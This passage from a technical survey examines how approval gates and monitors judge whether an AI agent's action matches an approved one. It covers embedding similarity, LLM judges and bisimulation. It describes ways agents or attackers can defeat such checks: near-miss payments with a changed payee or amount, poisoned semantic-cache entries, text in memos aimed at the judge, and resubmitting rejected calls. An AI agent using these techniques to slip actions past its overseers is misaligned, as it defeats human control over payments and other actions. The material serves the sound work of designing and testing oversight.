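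On questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, the filter cut calls to the language model by 5–6%. On a sample of the questions, it also raised F1, a measure of overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, by up to 10%. But it helped only the Qwen models and made the LLaMA models perform worse. The paper attributes this to differences in how the models reason. False matches could also contribute, if LLaMA models more often send a second query that looks like the first but is meant to find something new. Reading a sample of the skipped queries would help distinguish these explanations.

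Text similarity is a poor definition of redundancy. *LAMB* (2026), a paper on agents that work through long tasks, calls an action redundant if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task, and meets no precondition for a later step. By that definition, repeating a call exactly is often legitimate. An agent that checks an account balance, makes a payment and checks the balance again sends the same query twice but gets a different answer the second time. The two queries have a cosine similarity of 1, so a filter that looks only at text would skip the second check.

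The filter's dangerous error is the false match, where it treats two different actions as the same. If this happens with a search, the agent loses one result and can try again with other words. But if the agent has just paid "northwind" and then tries to pay "northwind-2", a false match leaves the second supplier unpaid.

### Same tool, different arguments

A matcher can avoid some false matches by comparing only calls to the same tool. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) notes that "check email" and "send email" are close in meaning but need different tools. *SpecBox* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) takes this precaution in its semantic cache, which stores earlier results and reuses them for similar requests. The cache reuses a tool's result only if the tool is the same, the call is deterministic, and the cosine similarity between the normalized calls is at least 0.8.

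The restriction leaves the arguments to the embedding, although every candidate false match in the GPT-4.1 test came from a difference in arguments.

Questions about industrial equipment are a good test of embedding similarity because they differ mainly in their parameters. In *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026) built a cache for questions about chillers and their sensors. They found that questions about different machines, sensors or dates could have cosine similarities above 0.95 because most of the wording was the same. When a user asked about the tonnage readings of two chillers in a week of December 2020, the cache returned an answer about the percentage load of one chiller in June 2020.

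A second model also failed to catch that error. The cache used cosine similarity only to find candidates. A small language model then scored each one against a threshold of 0.92, and it gave the wrong answer 0.97.

In a test with 80 questions, 48 were rewordings of questions in the cache and 32 were not. The cache answered 36 questions. Based on the published rates, 27 of those answers were right, and the other 9 went to questions without a stored answer, so 28% of those 32 questions got the answer to a different question. The cache missed 21 of the 48 rewordings. With a higher threshold, it would give fewer wrong answers but miss more rewordings.

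Merchant and colleagues propose extracting the machine, sensor and dates from each question, matching those exactly, and using similarity only for the rest. They haven't tested this, but *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) provides some supporting evidence. There, exact matching on a keyword produced fewer false matches and fewer missed ones than embedding similarity between whole queries, across a range of thresholds.

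Embedding models are particularly weak at distinguishing numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other gives 5%. A model passes if it places the correct answer closer to the question than the wrong one. Thirteen models averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, such as the 1200 in the payment example, the average was exactly 50%.

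This test is harder than telling two amounts apart. A model has to place 20% on the correct side of "over 15%", and it could fail even if it gives 1200 and 12000 clearly different embeddings. The result still shows that the distance between embeddings is a poor guide to the size of a number, so an overseer can't expect a tenfold overpayment to change the similarity score more than a rounding difference does.

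Average accuracy also varied by up to 12 percentage points depending on how the numbers were written, and Deng and colleagues conclude that models treat 8% and 0.08 differently. A matcher should therefore normalize numbers before embedding a call. Otherwise, a harmless change from 1200 to 1200.00 may lower the similarity score.

### Separating wording from meaning

Embeddings also have trouble with reversals of meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) explains that embedding models learn about words from the words around them, and that opposites tend to appear in the same surroundings. Cao gives the example of the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". In eight of nine models, this sentence was closer to its negation than to a paraphrase that people rated almost identical in meaning. In the ninth, the two were equally close.

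One example can mislead, though. Across the pairs that people had rated as very similar, the paraphrase was closer to the original sentence than the negation was about 77% of the time. Negation does change the embedding somewhat, but a paraphrase usually changes many more words and can lower the similarity score more.

Frias designed his study to separate these two influences. He measured shared wording as the number of words two texts have in common divided by the number of distinct words across the two. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" have three words in common out of five, or 0.6. In his collections, naturally written reversals scored about 0.72 against the original and faithful rewrites about 0.06, because people change only a word or two to reverse an instruction but nearly every word to restate it.

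A test made of such pairs mostly measures wording. When Frias simulated one, 13 of 18 combinations of model and task had an AUROC of exactly 0, meaning every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful rewrite. He had drawn two wrong conclusions from comparisons with this flaw before a review caught them.

His remedy was a two-by-two design that gives each original instruction variants of all four kinds. The table illustrates it with an invented original instruction, "Never pay an invoice without asking the owner."

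| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | Never pay any invoice without asking the owner. | Get the owner's consent before settling a bill. |
| **Opposite decision** | Always pay an invoice without asking the owner. | Settle bills at once, no consent needed. |

Comparing the columns shows how strongly the score follows wording. Within a column, the amount of shared wording is about equal, so comparing the rows shows how strongly the score follows the decision. The corpus had 20 originals and 80 pairs. Ten originals were for the task of telling whether two hypotheses are distinct, and ten were for telling whether a constraint survives rewriting.

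All nine model configurations distinguished similar from different wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.975 and 1. Their AUROCs on the decision ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The configuration from a system in use scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, no better than guessing.

The two strongest models distinguished reversals from paraphrases with the same amount of shared wording at AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. This is the comparison that matters most to a gate, and the result contradicts the common belief that embeddings cannot represent negation at all. The estimates are rough because each cell has only ten pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.

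A good AUROC isn't enough for a good gate, because a gate needs one threshold for all its inputs. The best thresholds for similarly worded and differently worded pairs differed by a median of 0.264. Frias tested five thresholds that he had found in use or in published advice. He scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of reversals caught and the share of faithful texts passed, where guessing scores 0.5. Across 90 combinations of model, threshold and task, the median score was 0.525 and the best was 0.700.

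### A guard that passed everything

The deployed system contained a drift guard, which checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps the meaning of the original. It raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between their embeddings falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that changed the meaning, and it caught none of them. One edit replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" for patients reporting chest tightness, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608.

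The guard also flagged none of 15 faithful rewrites, so it was passing everything. The lowest cosine among the broken instructions was 0.832, far above the threshold. A stricter threshold would not have fixed this, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the broken ones. Even a threshold tuned on the test data gave a balanced accuracy below 0.58.

The guard's scores did slightly worse than chance at ranking negated instructions (AUROC 0.433 and 0.442 in two collections of edits), and much worse for changed quantities or units (0.160 and 0.067) and for "must" weakened to "should" (0 and 0.125). Such small edits leave the text closer to the original than an honest rewrite does. The quantity figures are the most worrying for an overseer of payments.

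Ordinary testing would have found the problem if it had included pairs with similar wording and opposite meaning, but the test suites of the four components that Frias audited contained none.

### Repairs that did not last

Frias tested the obvious fixes against pass marks he had set beforehand. When he replaced the guard's embedding model with the one that had done best in his audit, balanced accuracy was 0.433 on separately written examples. A rule that considered shared wording as well as cosine, which he had predicted would pass, scored 0.750 on the first collection but 0.533 on the separately written one. An entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, dropped from an AUROC of 0.831 to 0.533.

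The combined rule failed because the relation between wording and meaning depends on who writes the text. Faithful rewrites shared between 0.11 and 0.50 of their wording with the original in the first collection, and between 0.06 and 0.79 in the other. A team that tested the rule only on its own examples would have deployed a rule that performed close to chance.

Training an embedding model specifically on negation helps more. Truong and colleagues took 31,000 sentences, had a language model write four negated and two hedged versions of each, and retrained an embedding model to place the negated versions farther from the originals. On a search benchmark where guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 8.1% and the retrained one 40.6%. The retrained model's average score on general benchmarks fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but its retrieval score fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

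This training may not help with every dangerous edit. It treats a hedged sentence ("I will probably go to school") as a match for the plain one, so it could bring the embeddings of "should" and "must" sentences closer together. Cao proposes a remedy that needs less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and gives more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases. A designer can then use the weighted embeddings for checks and the ordinary ones for search.

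The evidence against similarity gates is limited. Frias used small collections, one annotator and one deployed system, and tested short instructions rather than tool calls. Tool calls may well be harder to tell apart, because two calls to `send_payment` share the tool name and every argument name, so changing the payee changes only a small part of the text. The chiller results suggest the same problem, but they also come from questions in ordinary language. A designer who wants to use embeddings on tool calls should build a two-by-two test from real calls and have somebody else write part of it.

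### Deliberate collisions

The errors so far have come from ordinary text, but an adversary can also look for them deliberately. With exact matching, deliberate matches are hard to find because changing a single byte greatly changes the digest, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. A near miss therefore doesn't help the adversary choose what to try next.

Two phrasings of the same request must get nearly the same embedding, or the matcher fails. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, therefore describe the keys of a semantic cache as fuzzy hashes, which give similar inputs similar outputs. No function can do this and also have the avalanche effect, in which a small change to the input changes the output drastically.

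The similarity threshold sets a region around each stored text's embedding, and any text whose embedding falls in that region counts as a match. The region has to be wide enough to include honest rewordings, but it will also include some texts with a different meaning. Because small edits move an embedding only a little, an adversary can also move a text toward the region through a series of small edits.

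A short formula in the paper shows how a wide region leads to wrong matches even without an adversary. Let *h* be the share of requests that match a stored entry, and let *v* be the share for which the stored answer would be right. At most *v* of all requests can be correct matches, so the share of matches that are wrong is at least 1 − *v*/*h*. If the stored answer suits 30% of requests but the cache matches 40%, at least a quarter of its matches are wrong. The formula gives no useful bound when *h* is smaller than *v*, so the evidence that a cautious cache is open to attack comes from experiments.

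In those experiments, an attacker could usually make a cache return planted content to another user who asked something harmless. The attack worked against caching services from Amazon and Microsoft, and often against embedding models the attacker hadn't used to prepare it. In one demonstration, a trading agent placed a sell order when a user asked about market news.

Keeping a separate cache for each user stops an attacker from reaching other users but reduces reuse. It wouldn't help an approval gate, because the same agent writes both the call the owner approves and the call that runs. Mixing a secret text into every key before embedding the key helped less than separate caches. It lowered the rate of planted matches by at most 21 percentage points, and the attack still worked most of the time.

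### Looking at the text again

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, propose a defence that goes back to the stored text. They start by noting that any threshold that admits a right match also admits every wrong match with an equal or higher cosine similarity. Such wrong matches are common in practice. On a set of 63,796 real chatbot prompts, with a threshold of 0.90, only 15.8% of matches were between prompts that the benchmark counted as equivalent.

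They also argue that no better method of comparing the two embeddings can fully solve this, because an embedding compresses a text and later steps can't recover what the compression discards. In one test, a classifier given only the two embeddings blocked 61.5% of poisoned matches, and 76.3% when also given the embedding of the stored answer.

The defence relies on a pattern in known attacks. A poisoned entry combines a rewording of an ordinary question, which produces the match, with extra text that steers the answer. The defence deletes parts of the stored question *k*, embeds each shortened version *s*, and checks whether any of them is closer to the incoming question *q* than the full text is:

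Deletion Gain = max over *s* of cos(*s*, *q*) − cos(*k*, *q*)

Each letter inside a cosine stands for the embedding of the text it labels. Deleting part of an honest rewording usually removes something relevant, so the similarity falls and the gain is negative, whereas deleting the steering text from a poisoned entry raises the similarity.

Removing a harmless phrase such as "please answer this question" also raises the similarity, so Deletion Gain alone rejected between 48% and 94% of valid matches on entries with such phrases. The defence therefore adds an Answer Check, which tests whether the stored answer depends on the deleted text, and rejects a match only if it fails both tests. This reduced false rejections on those entries to between 6% and 13%.

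The defence blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of poisoned entries across three classes of attack, with its thresholds set to reject about 5% of ordinary valid matches. In the class where it blocked the fewest, the attack success rate fell from 30.0% to 0.6%. A language model judge blocked 69.5% in its worst class and took 4.4 seconds per match, compared with 0.021 milliseconds for the defence, which computes its embeddings when an entry enters the cache. Raising the cosine threshold until it also rejected 5% of valid matches blocked only 24% in the worst class.

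Attackers who know about the defence can weaken it, but text that hides the steering part well tends to steer badly. The success rate of the most successful of five adapted attacks fell from 58.7% to 8.7%. That is a large reduction for a cache of answers, but 8.7% is far too high for a gate that guards payments.

The defence is also poorly suited to payments. It looks for added text that the gate could delete, but variant (d) replaces one amount with another. The Answer Check also needs a stored answer, and an approved call that hasn't run yet doesn't have one.

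### The payment example under embedding similarity

Variants (c) and (d) each change only one value, while variant (b) may change several words of the memo. If the score reflects wording, (c) and (d) can score as more similar to the approved call than (b) does. Any threshold that accepts the harmless memo would then also accept the wrong payee and the tenfold amount. How often this happens depends on the embedding model, so the designer has to measure it.

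Variants (e) and (g) always match with a cosine of 1, just as they always match under exact matching. Variant (a) also has a cosine of 1 if the program first puts both calls into canonical form. Each half of (f), like (d), changes only the amount.

An approval gate should therefore compare the tool, payee, amount and currency exactly, and use similarity for the memo at most. That rejects (c), (d) and (f) and tolerates some rewording in (b). The memo still needs care, because "Invoice 4471" and "Invoice 4417" differ only in the order of two digits. If the invoice number matters to the supplier, it should be a separate argument that the gate can match exactly.

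Comparing free text separately also removes one way for a near-miss action to pass as a match. If the matcher embeds the whole call, an agent that writes the memo controls much of the text that determines the similarity score. When both calls contain the same long memo, a changed payee makes up less of the embedded text, so the score may stay high despite the change.

Embedding similarity is more useful for raising alarms, where the dangerous error is a false non-match. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an agent is emailing out a confidential document. The overseer has to check the body of the email, and an agent can get past an exact matcher by changing one word of it. An embedding matcher with a low threshold would probably still flag the message, and a false match would only mean that somebody reads a harmless email.

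## Language models as judges of equivalence

An embedding model processes each action separately, so a matcher built on embeddings never compares the two texts directly. A language model can read both actions together, along with the user's request and the tool's documentation. This takes more compute per comparison, and the model's errors are harder to predict.

### Testing entailment in both directions

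One description entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment test labels a pair of descriptions as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and counts two actions as the same if each description entails the other.

Two action descriptions are equivalent only if each entails the other. "Pay Northwind 1,200 dollars for invoice 4471" entails "Pay Northwind 1,200 dollars", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one, because the money could be for another invoice. Entailment in one direction can still show that a specific call falls within a broader permission, such as permission to pay Northwind up to 1,500 dollars.

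Small entailment models are trained mostly on pairs of ordinary sentences and perform poorly on tool calls. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* compared one of them, DeBERTa-v3-large, with GPT-4.1 on pairs of actions from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as managing a calendar. The two models agreed on only 41.6% of pairs. Four general-purpose language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on 95% to 98% of pairs, but three of them are also from OpenAI and could make the same mistakes as GPT-4.1.

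### What published judges may accept

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for the comparison. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) give their judge the user's request, the tool's schema (its description and arguments) and both calls. They instruct it to check whether the tool names match, whether the values mean the same thing (as "NYC" and "New York" do), and whether the user would get the same result. The judge writes out its reasoning and then answers YES or NO.

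The schema can settle questions that the calls leave open, such as whether a missing currency means dollars, and the request can show what an abbreviation stands for. But the judge can also use the request to form its own view of what the agent should have done, and published instructions differ on whether to allow that.

*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that compares an agent's call with a reference call that people have checked. The judge may use the request to interpret the values, but not to add requirements to the reference or override it, so a plausible call still fails if its meaning differs from the reference's. Tool names must match exactly. Arguments may differ in format or use an alias, but the judge treats dates strictly, so a range of dates doesn't match a single day.

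*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference "for guidance only". Its judge passes a call if all the argument values are sensible for the request. Suppose the owner asks an agent to pay Northwind's latest invoice and approves a payment of 1,200, but the agent sends 1,350. Under these instructions, the judge could accept 1,350 by assuming that a newer invoice has arrived. The rule by Xu and colleagues requires the judge to reject it. The looser rule suits a benchmark where a request has many good answers, but at an approval gate it lets the judge replace the owner's decision with its own.

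A strict rule reproduces any mistake in the reference. Three reviewers checked 300 references in *PluginEval*, and each found between 3% and 4% invalid. Such mistakes matter less for an approval gate, because the reference is whatever the owner approved.

Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, accept rephrasings that serve the same function. If the answer key expects one call to a tool, they compare that call with the agent's last call to the same tool. An agent that pays the wrong supplier and then the right one would therefore pass, so an overseer of payments has to compare every call.

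People who checked these judges' verdicts mostly agreed with them. The judge used by Jain and colleagues matched the majority of human annotators on 92.4% of calls, while two annotators agreed with each other on 96.8%. For the judge in *PluginEval*, three reviewers confirmed between 94.3% and 97% of 300 verdicts. They confirmed all 100 verdicts about missing or unwanted calls, which a program can detect from tool names, and between 91.5% and 95.5% of the other 200, which depended on the arguments.

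### Recursive Semantic Divergence

The entailment labels can also measure how consistently an agent behaves over a whole run. Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD), which appeared in October 2026, adapts bisimulation, a way of comparing states by the behavior that follows from them. It defines the distance between two actions as:

- 0 if each entails the other
- 1 if either contradicts the other
- 0.5 otherwise

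Suppose an agent starts two independent runs from the same point, and let *d*ₜ be the distance between their actions at step *t*. RSD is the average, over all such pairs of runs, of this sum:

*d*₀ + γ*d*₁ + γ²*d*₂ + …

The discount factor γ gives later disagreements less weight. The experiments use γ = 0.8, so the sum can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

In an example from *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, one run books a hotel and then a flight, another books the flight first, and both then confirm. Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD) pairs actions by their position in the run, so the first two pairs count as contradictions and the last as entailment, and the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0, or 1.8. The customer may well end up with the same bookings either way, so RSD can count a harmless change of order as disagreement.

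Computing the average directly would take many runs from every point an agent might reach, so the method trains a small neural network to estimate it. GPT-4.1 first labels pairs of actions from recorded runs. An embedding model then turns the history up to a point, *s*, into a vector, which the network converts into another vector, φ(*s*). The estimated RSD is 2α‖φ(*s*)‖², where α is a fixed constant. The network therefore learns to produce longer vectors for points from which runs tend to diverge.

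The training target for two histories, *s* and *s*′, adds the labels for the next three steps to the network's own estimate of what follows:

*d*₀ + γ*d*₁ + γ²*d*₂ + γ³*U*(*s*₃, *s*₃′)

Here *U* is the network's estimated distance between the two runs' histories after three steps. For two different histories, this distance also includes the angle between their vectors. Once trained, the network can score a new point without more runs or labels.

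If the labels are right, an RSD of 0.1 means that two independent choices aren't equivalent at most 20% of the time, because actions that aren't equivalent are at least 0.5 apart. So at least 80% of the agent's choices at that point belong to one class of equivalent actions. This argument assumes that entailment is transitive, and a model's labels may not be.

The paper also bounds the effect of wrong labels. The bound is at least the judge's largest error on any pair, divided by 1 − γ. GPT-4.1 labelled some identical calls contradictory, which is an error of 1, so the bound is at least 5. The score's whole range is also 5, so the bound does not limit the effect of this judge's errors.

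### Training agents to be consistent

The paper trained Qwen models with RSD as a reward, then ran each model eight times per task on ToolSandbox and on τ²-bench, which simulates airline customer service. For each task, it measured how quickly the agent made progress in each run and divided the standard deviation of those speeds by their mean. The table shows how much this variation changed compared with the untrained model.

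| Model | τ²-bench | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion parameters | −30.9% | −50.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | +14.2% | −26.8% |
| Qwen-3.5, 4 billion parameters | −20.0% | −10.8% |
| Qwen-3.5, 9 billion parameters | −10.8% | −2.6% |

Final progress on the tasks also improved in all eight settings. But the Qwen-2.5 results come from only eight test tasks per benchmark, and for the smallest model on τ²-bench, ordinary training on expert runs reduced variation by 28.0%, almost as much as RSD did.

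The paper traces the one increase to a task on which the trained agent failed more often. Its average progress on that task fell from 0.375 to 0.125. The spread between runs fell proportionally less, so the ratio of spread to average rose. RSD can't distinguish an agent that always succeeds from one that always fails.

GPT-4.1 also compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model's runs before and after training. Measured this way, RSD fell by 52.8% on ToolSandbox but didn't improve on τ²-bench (0.873 before and 0.875 after). GPT-4.1 also supplied the training labels, so part of the ToolSandbox gain could come from fitting its labeling patterns. The variation in progress is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the judge.

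### A validation that exact matching would pass

The main evidence for GPT-4.1 as a judge is a test on three kinds of call pairs. It labelled 97.6% of identical calls as entailment, 93.9% of same-tool calls with different arguments as contradiction, and all calls to different tools as contradiction. It also agreed with a human annotator on 29 of 30 pairs.

The paper sorted the pairs by whether the tool and arguments were identical, so a program that only compares the text of two calls would score 100% on all three groups. This is a problem because judges are meant to improve on such a program.

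The hard cases are different texts with the same effect, such as variant (a), and nearly identical texts with different effects, such as (c) and (d). The group with different arguments mixes the two kinds, and a judge that called every difference in text a contradiction would get a perfect score on it. The score for different tools has the same weakness. A company may have two payment tools that do the same thing, and calling those payments contradictory would be a false non-match.

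The human check avoids this problem but is too small to estimate the agreement rate precisely. With 29 agreements out of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to almost 100%. The pairs were also a random sample, so few were likely to be near misses.

A better test would sort pairs of actions by their effect. For each tool, the designer would write near-miss pairs, which look alike but have different effects, and pairs that look different but have the same effect. Someone who knows the tool would label the pairs, and the designer would report the error rate for each kind separately. To show with 95% confidence that the judge's false match rate on near-miss pairs is below 1%, the test would need about 300 such pairs, all judged correctly.

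### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

Many tool calls contain a program, such as a script to run or a database query, so research on program equivalence tests judges on real hard cases. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines two programs as equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, so any judge will make mistakes or leave some pairs undecided.

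EquiBench tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time. The best score by any model was 91.2% when the programs differed only in variable names, but 62.3% and 68.8% in the two hardest categories. Models tended to call programs different after a large restructuring, even when the behavior was the same.

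Those results are now out of date. *SCRBench* (October 2026) found that stronger models get nearly every verdict right when asked whether an edited program still behaves like the original. Weaker models did worse as the number of successive edits grew, and some favored one answer regardless of which programs they were comparing. *SCRBench* also asks models which edit changed the behavior, because a correct yes or no doesn't prove that a model understood the change. An overseer can likewise require the judge to name the argument that differs between two actions, and then check the answer with a program.

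Language models still struggle to judge whether programs written by people are equivalent. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested them on such programs in C++, Java and Python. As the underlying problems got harder, models more often called different programs equivalent, which is the dangerous error at an approval gate. They also relied partly on how similar the programs looked.

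Length has a similar effect on a related task. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asked 14 models whether C programs had particular properties. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.3% of the properties that held and 92.0% of those that didn't. For programs of 101 to 200 lines, its accuracy on properties that didn't hold fell to 77.7%, while its accuracy on those that held stayed stable. If judges of equivalence behave the same way, an agent could more easily hide a small change in a long script.

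*EquiBench* used several definitions of equivalence, and the prompt stated which one applied. Graphics-card programs could be equivalent even if their outputs differed by rounding errors, and assembly programs only had to match in the specified output registers. A model judging whether two payments are the same needs similar instructions, for example that the account, amount, currency and date must match but the wording of the memo can differ.

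### Judging whether two queries are equivalent

Two database queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) reports two sets of results for GPT-4-series models, which show that a single accuracy figure can be very misleading. The percentages below follow from the published precision and recall.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
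| Different queries judged equivalent (false matches) | 18% | 0% |
| Equivalent queries judged different (false non-matches) | 11% | 45% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 68% |
| Accuracy of always answering "equivalent" | 81% | 73% |

The second result is less accurate than giving the same answer every time. An approval gate would still do better with the second result's error rates, because the judge never accepted a different query as equivalent. The rates are consistent with sets of only 58 and 77 pairs, so the actual rate of false matches in the second case could still be well above zero.

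*SQLGovernor* (2025) notes that model judges tend to answer "equivalent" and have limited accuracy on complex queries. It addresses this by having a model first describe where each output field of a query comes from, starting with the innermost part of the query. The judge then compares the two queries field by field.

Newer work relies on evidence that a program can check. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) presents a tool that looks for a counterexample, meaning a database on which the two queries return different results. Anyone can run both queries on that database to confirm the difference, so the verdict "different" no longer depends on trusting a model.

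Such evidence is needed because models that rewrite queries often change their meaning. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) cites an industrial study in which roughly a third of more than 3,100 model-written rewrites returned different results from the original. But failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that two queries are the same. In one set of query pairs that an earlier tool had reported as "checked", a fifth were different, and for two of those pairs the difference appeared only on databases with over a thousand rows.

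A gate that must reliably establish that two actions are the same therefore needs a proof. *SeQLean* (November 2026) turns a pair of queries into a statement in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its definition of equivalence compares the rows and ignores the column labels. That is reasonable for most people reading a table, but a program that later looks up a column by its label could fail. Most tools have no mathematical description of what they do, so this approach works only for queries and some programs.

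### Keeping the judge reliable under pressure

An agent writes the arguments that the judge reads, so a memo or an email body can contain text aimed at the judge, such as text posing as an instruction or as evidence that the call has already passed. A language model receives this text in the same form as its real instructions and may confuse the two. Telling the judge to treat arguments as data helps, but the protection depends on the judge following that instruction.

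A stronger remedy is to limit the judge to free text, as with embeddings. Code compares all the other parsed fields exactly, and the judge receives the free-text fields only if those match. Each free-text field is clearly labelled, and the judge answers in a fixed format. Even if the judge is completely misled, the only difference it can wrongly approve is in free text, such as a memo. This also keeps numbers and identifiers away from a model that might treat "northwind-2" as an alias of "northwind".

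Even without any deception, a judge that sees only the calls lacks the state information it needs to reject variants (e) and (g). Code therefore has to check whether the approval is still unused and whether the payee's name still refers to the same account.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) gives its judge the database schema, both queries, and the rows that each query returned. The rows can reveal a difference that is hard to see in the queries' text, but two different queries may still return the same rows on a particular database. This method also works only for actions that are safe to run before the judge gives its verdict.

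A judge's verdict may also depend on which call comes first or how the instructions are worded. RSD's distance is symmetric by design, because it requires entailment in both directions and counts a contradiction in either. A prompted judge that receives one call as the reference and the other as the candidate isn't guaranteed to be symmetric. The overseer can ask it twice, swapping the calls the second time, and combine the answers like those of two matchers, so that a payment matches only if the judge answers "same" both times.

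To test the wording of the instructions, the designer can run several versions on labelled pairs and look at the pairs whose verdicts change. *Taming SQL Complexity* also recommends measuring stability, the share of pairs that get the same verdict in repeated runs. Stability is useful only alongside the error rates, because a judge that always answers "same" is perfectly stable however often it is wrong. At a gate, the program should also store each verdict and reuse it, so that an agent can't resubmit a rejected call until the judge happens to accept it.

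Calibrating the instructions can take many rounds of human review. *Know Your Context Bank* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash compare pairs of database queries independently, and kept a pair only when the two judges closely agreed. A human expert ruled on their disagreements over fourteen rounds, and each round led to changes in the instructions or the agreement rule. In the last ten rounds, the expert didn't know which model had given which answer. By the end, the expert found almost nothing to correct. The project could discard disputed pairs because it was collecting training data, but an approval gate has to send them to a person.

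## Comparing actions by their effects

A matcher can run two actions and compare the resulting states, whereas a language model that judges the calls has to predict their effects. The matcher can then treat calls to differently named payment tools as the same when they have the same effect, and distinguish identical calls when their effects differ.

### Equivalence in a given state

Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn to act from rewards, offers an exact definition. It describes the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and a reward *r*(*s*, *a*). Actions *a* and *b* are equivalent in state *s* if both of these hold:

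- *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *b*) for every state *s*′
- *r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *b*)

If each action has only one possible result, the first condition means that both actions lead to the same next state. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses that condition alone to define redundant actions. Whether two actions are equivalent can depend on the state. For example, paying "northwind" and paying "northwind-2" are equivalent while both names refer to the same account, but stop being equivalent if somebody changes the account for one of them.

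Variant (f) replaces one call with two, so judging it requires a definition of equivalence for sequences. *More Efficient Exploration with Symbolic Priors on Action Sequence Equivalences* (2021) treats two sequences as equivalent in a state if they lead to the same final state. In its example, opening a door twice has the same effect as opening it once. A second payment does change the final state, so (e) is not equivalent to a single payment, but (f) may well be.

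Requiring two actions to produce exactly the same state is too strict, because even two payments made a second apart leave different timestamps. Bisimulation solves this by grouping states that differ only in ways that never matter. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. To find the groups, a program starts with all states in one group and repeatedly splits any group whose members differ in reward or in those probabilities. Two actions then have the same effect if they give the same reward and lead to each group with the same probability.

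### A distance between states

Bisimulation is still fragile, as Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out. The probabilities are usually estimates, and a tiny error in one of them is enough to separate two states. They therefore replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and with the weights they suggest, it is:

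*d*(*s*, *t*) = max over *a* of [(1 − γ) |*r*(*s*, *a*) − *r*(*t*, *a*)| + γ *K*(*P*(· | *s*, *a*), *P*(· | *t*, *a*))]

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. *K* is the Kantorovich distance between two sets of probabilities. It is the smallest total movement that turns one set into the other, where each amount of probability moved between two states is multiplied by the distance *d* between them. Because *d* appears on both sides of the formula, a program starts with every distance at 0 and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

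Suppose that in state *s* the address book holds the right account for Northwind, and in state *t* a wrong one. The only action is a monthly payment, with a reward of 1 if the money reaches Northwind and 0 if it doesn't. State *s* never changes. In state *t*, there is a 50% chance each month that somebody corrects the entry. Turning one set of probabilities into the other means moving half the probability between *s* and *t*, which costs *d*/2. With γ = 0.9, this gives:

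*d* = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × *d*/2

The repeated calculation gives 0, 0.1, 0.145, 0.165 and so on, approaching 0.18. If nobody ever corrects the entry, the equation becomes *d* = 0.1 + 0.9*d*, and the distance is 1, the maximum. The next payment goes astray in both cases, so the entire difference between 0.18 and 1 comes from later payments.

*Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) describes a similar formula for actions, the lax bisimulation metric. It measures the distance between action *a* in state *s* and action *b* in state *t* by comparing their rewards and the states that follow. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) notes that the two actions can have different names. Setting *t* = *s* compares two actions in the same state. Suppose the agent in the address-book example can also edit the entry. An edit that leaves the entry right and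 one that leaves it wrong may have the same immediate reward, but the distance between them is 0.9 × 0.18, or about 0.16, because of the payments that follow.

### Changing what the reward measures

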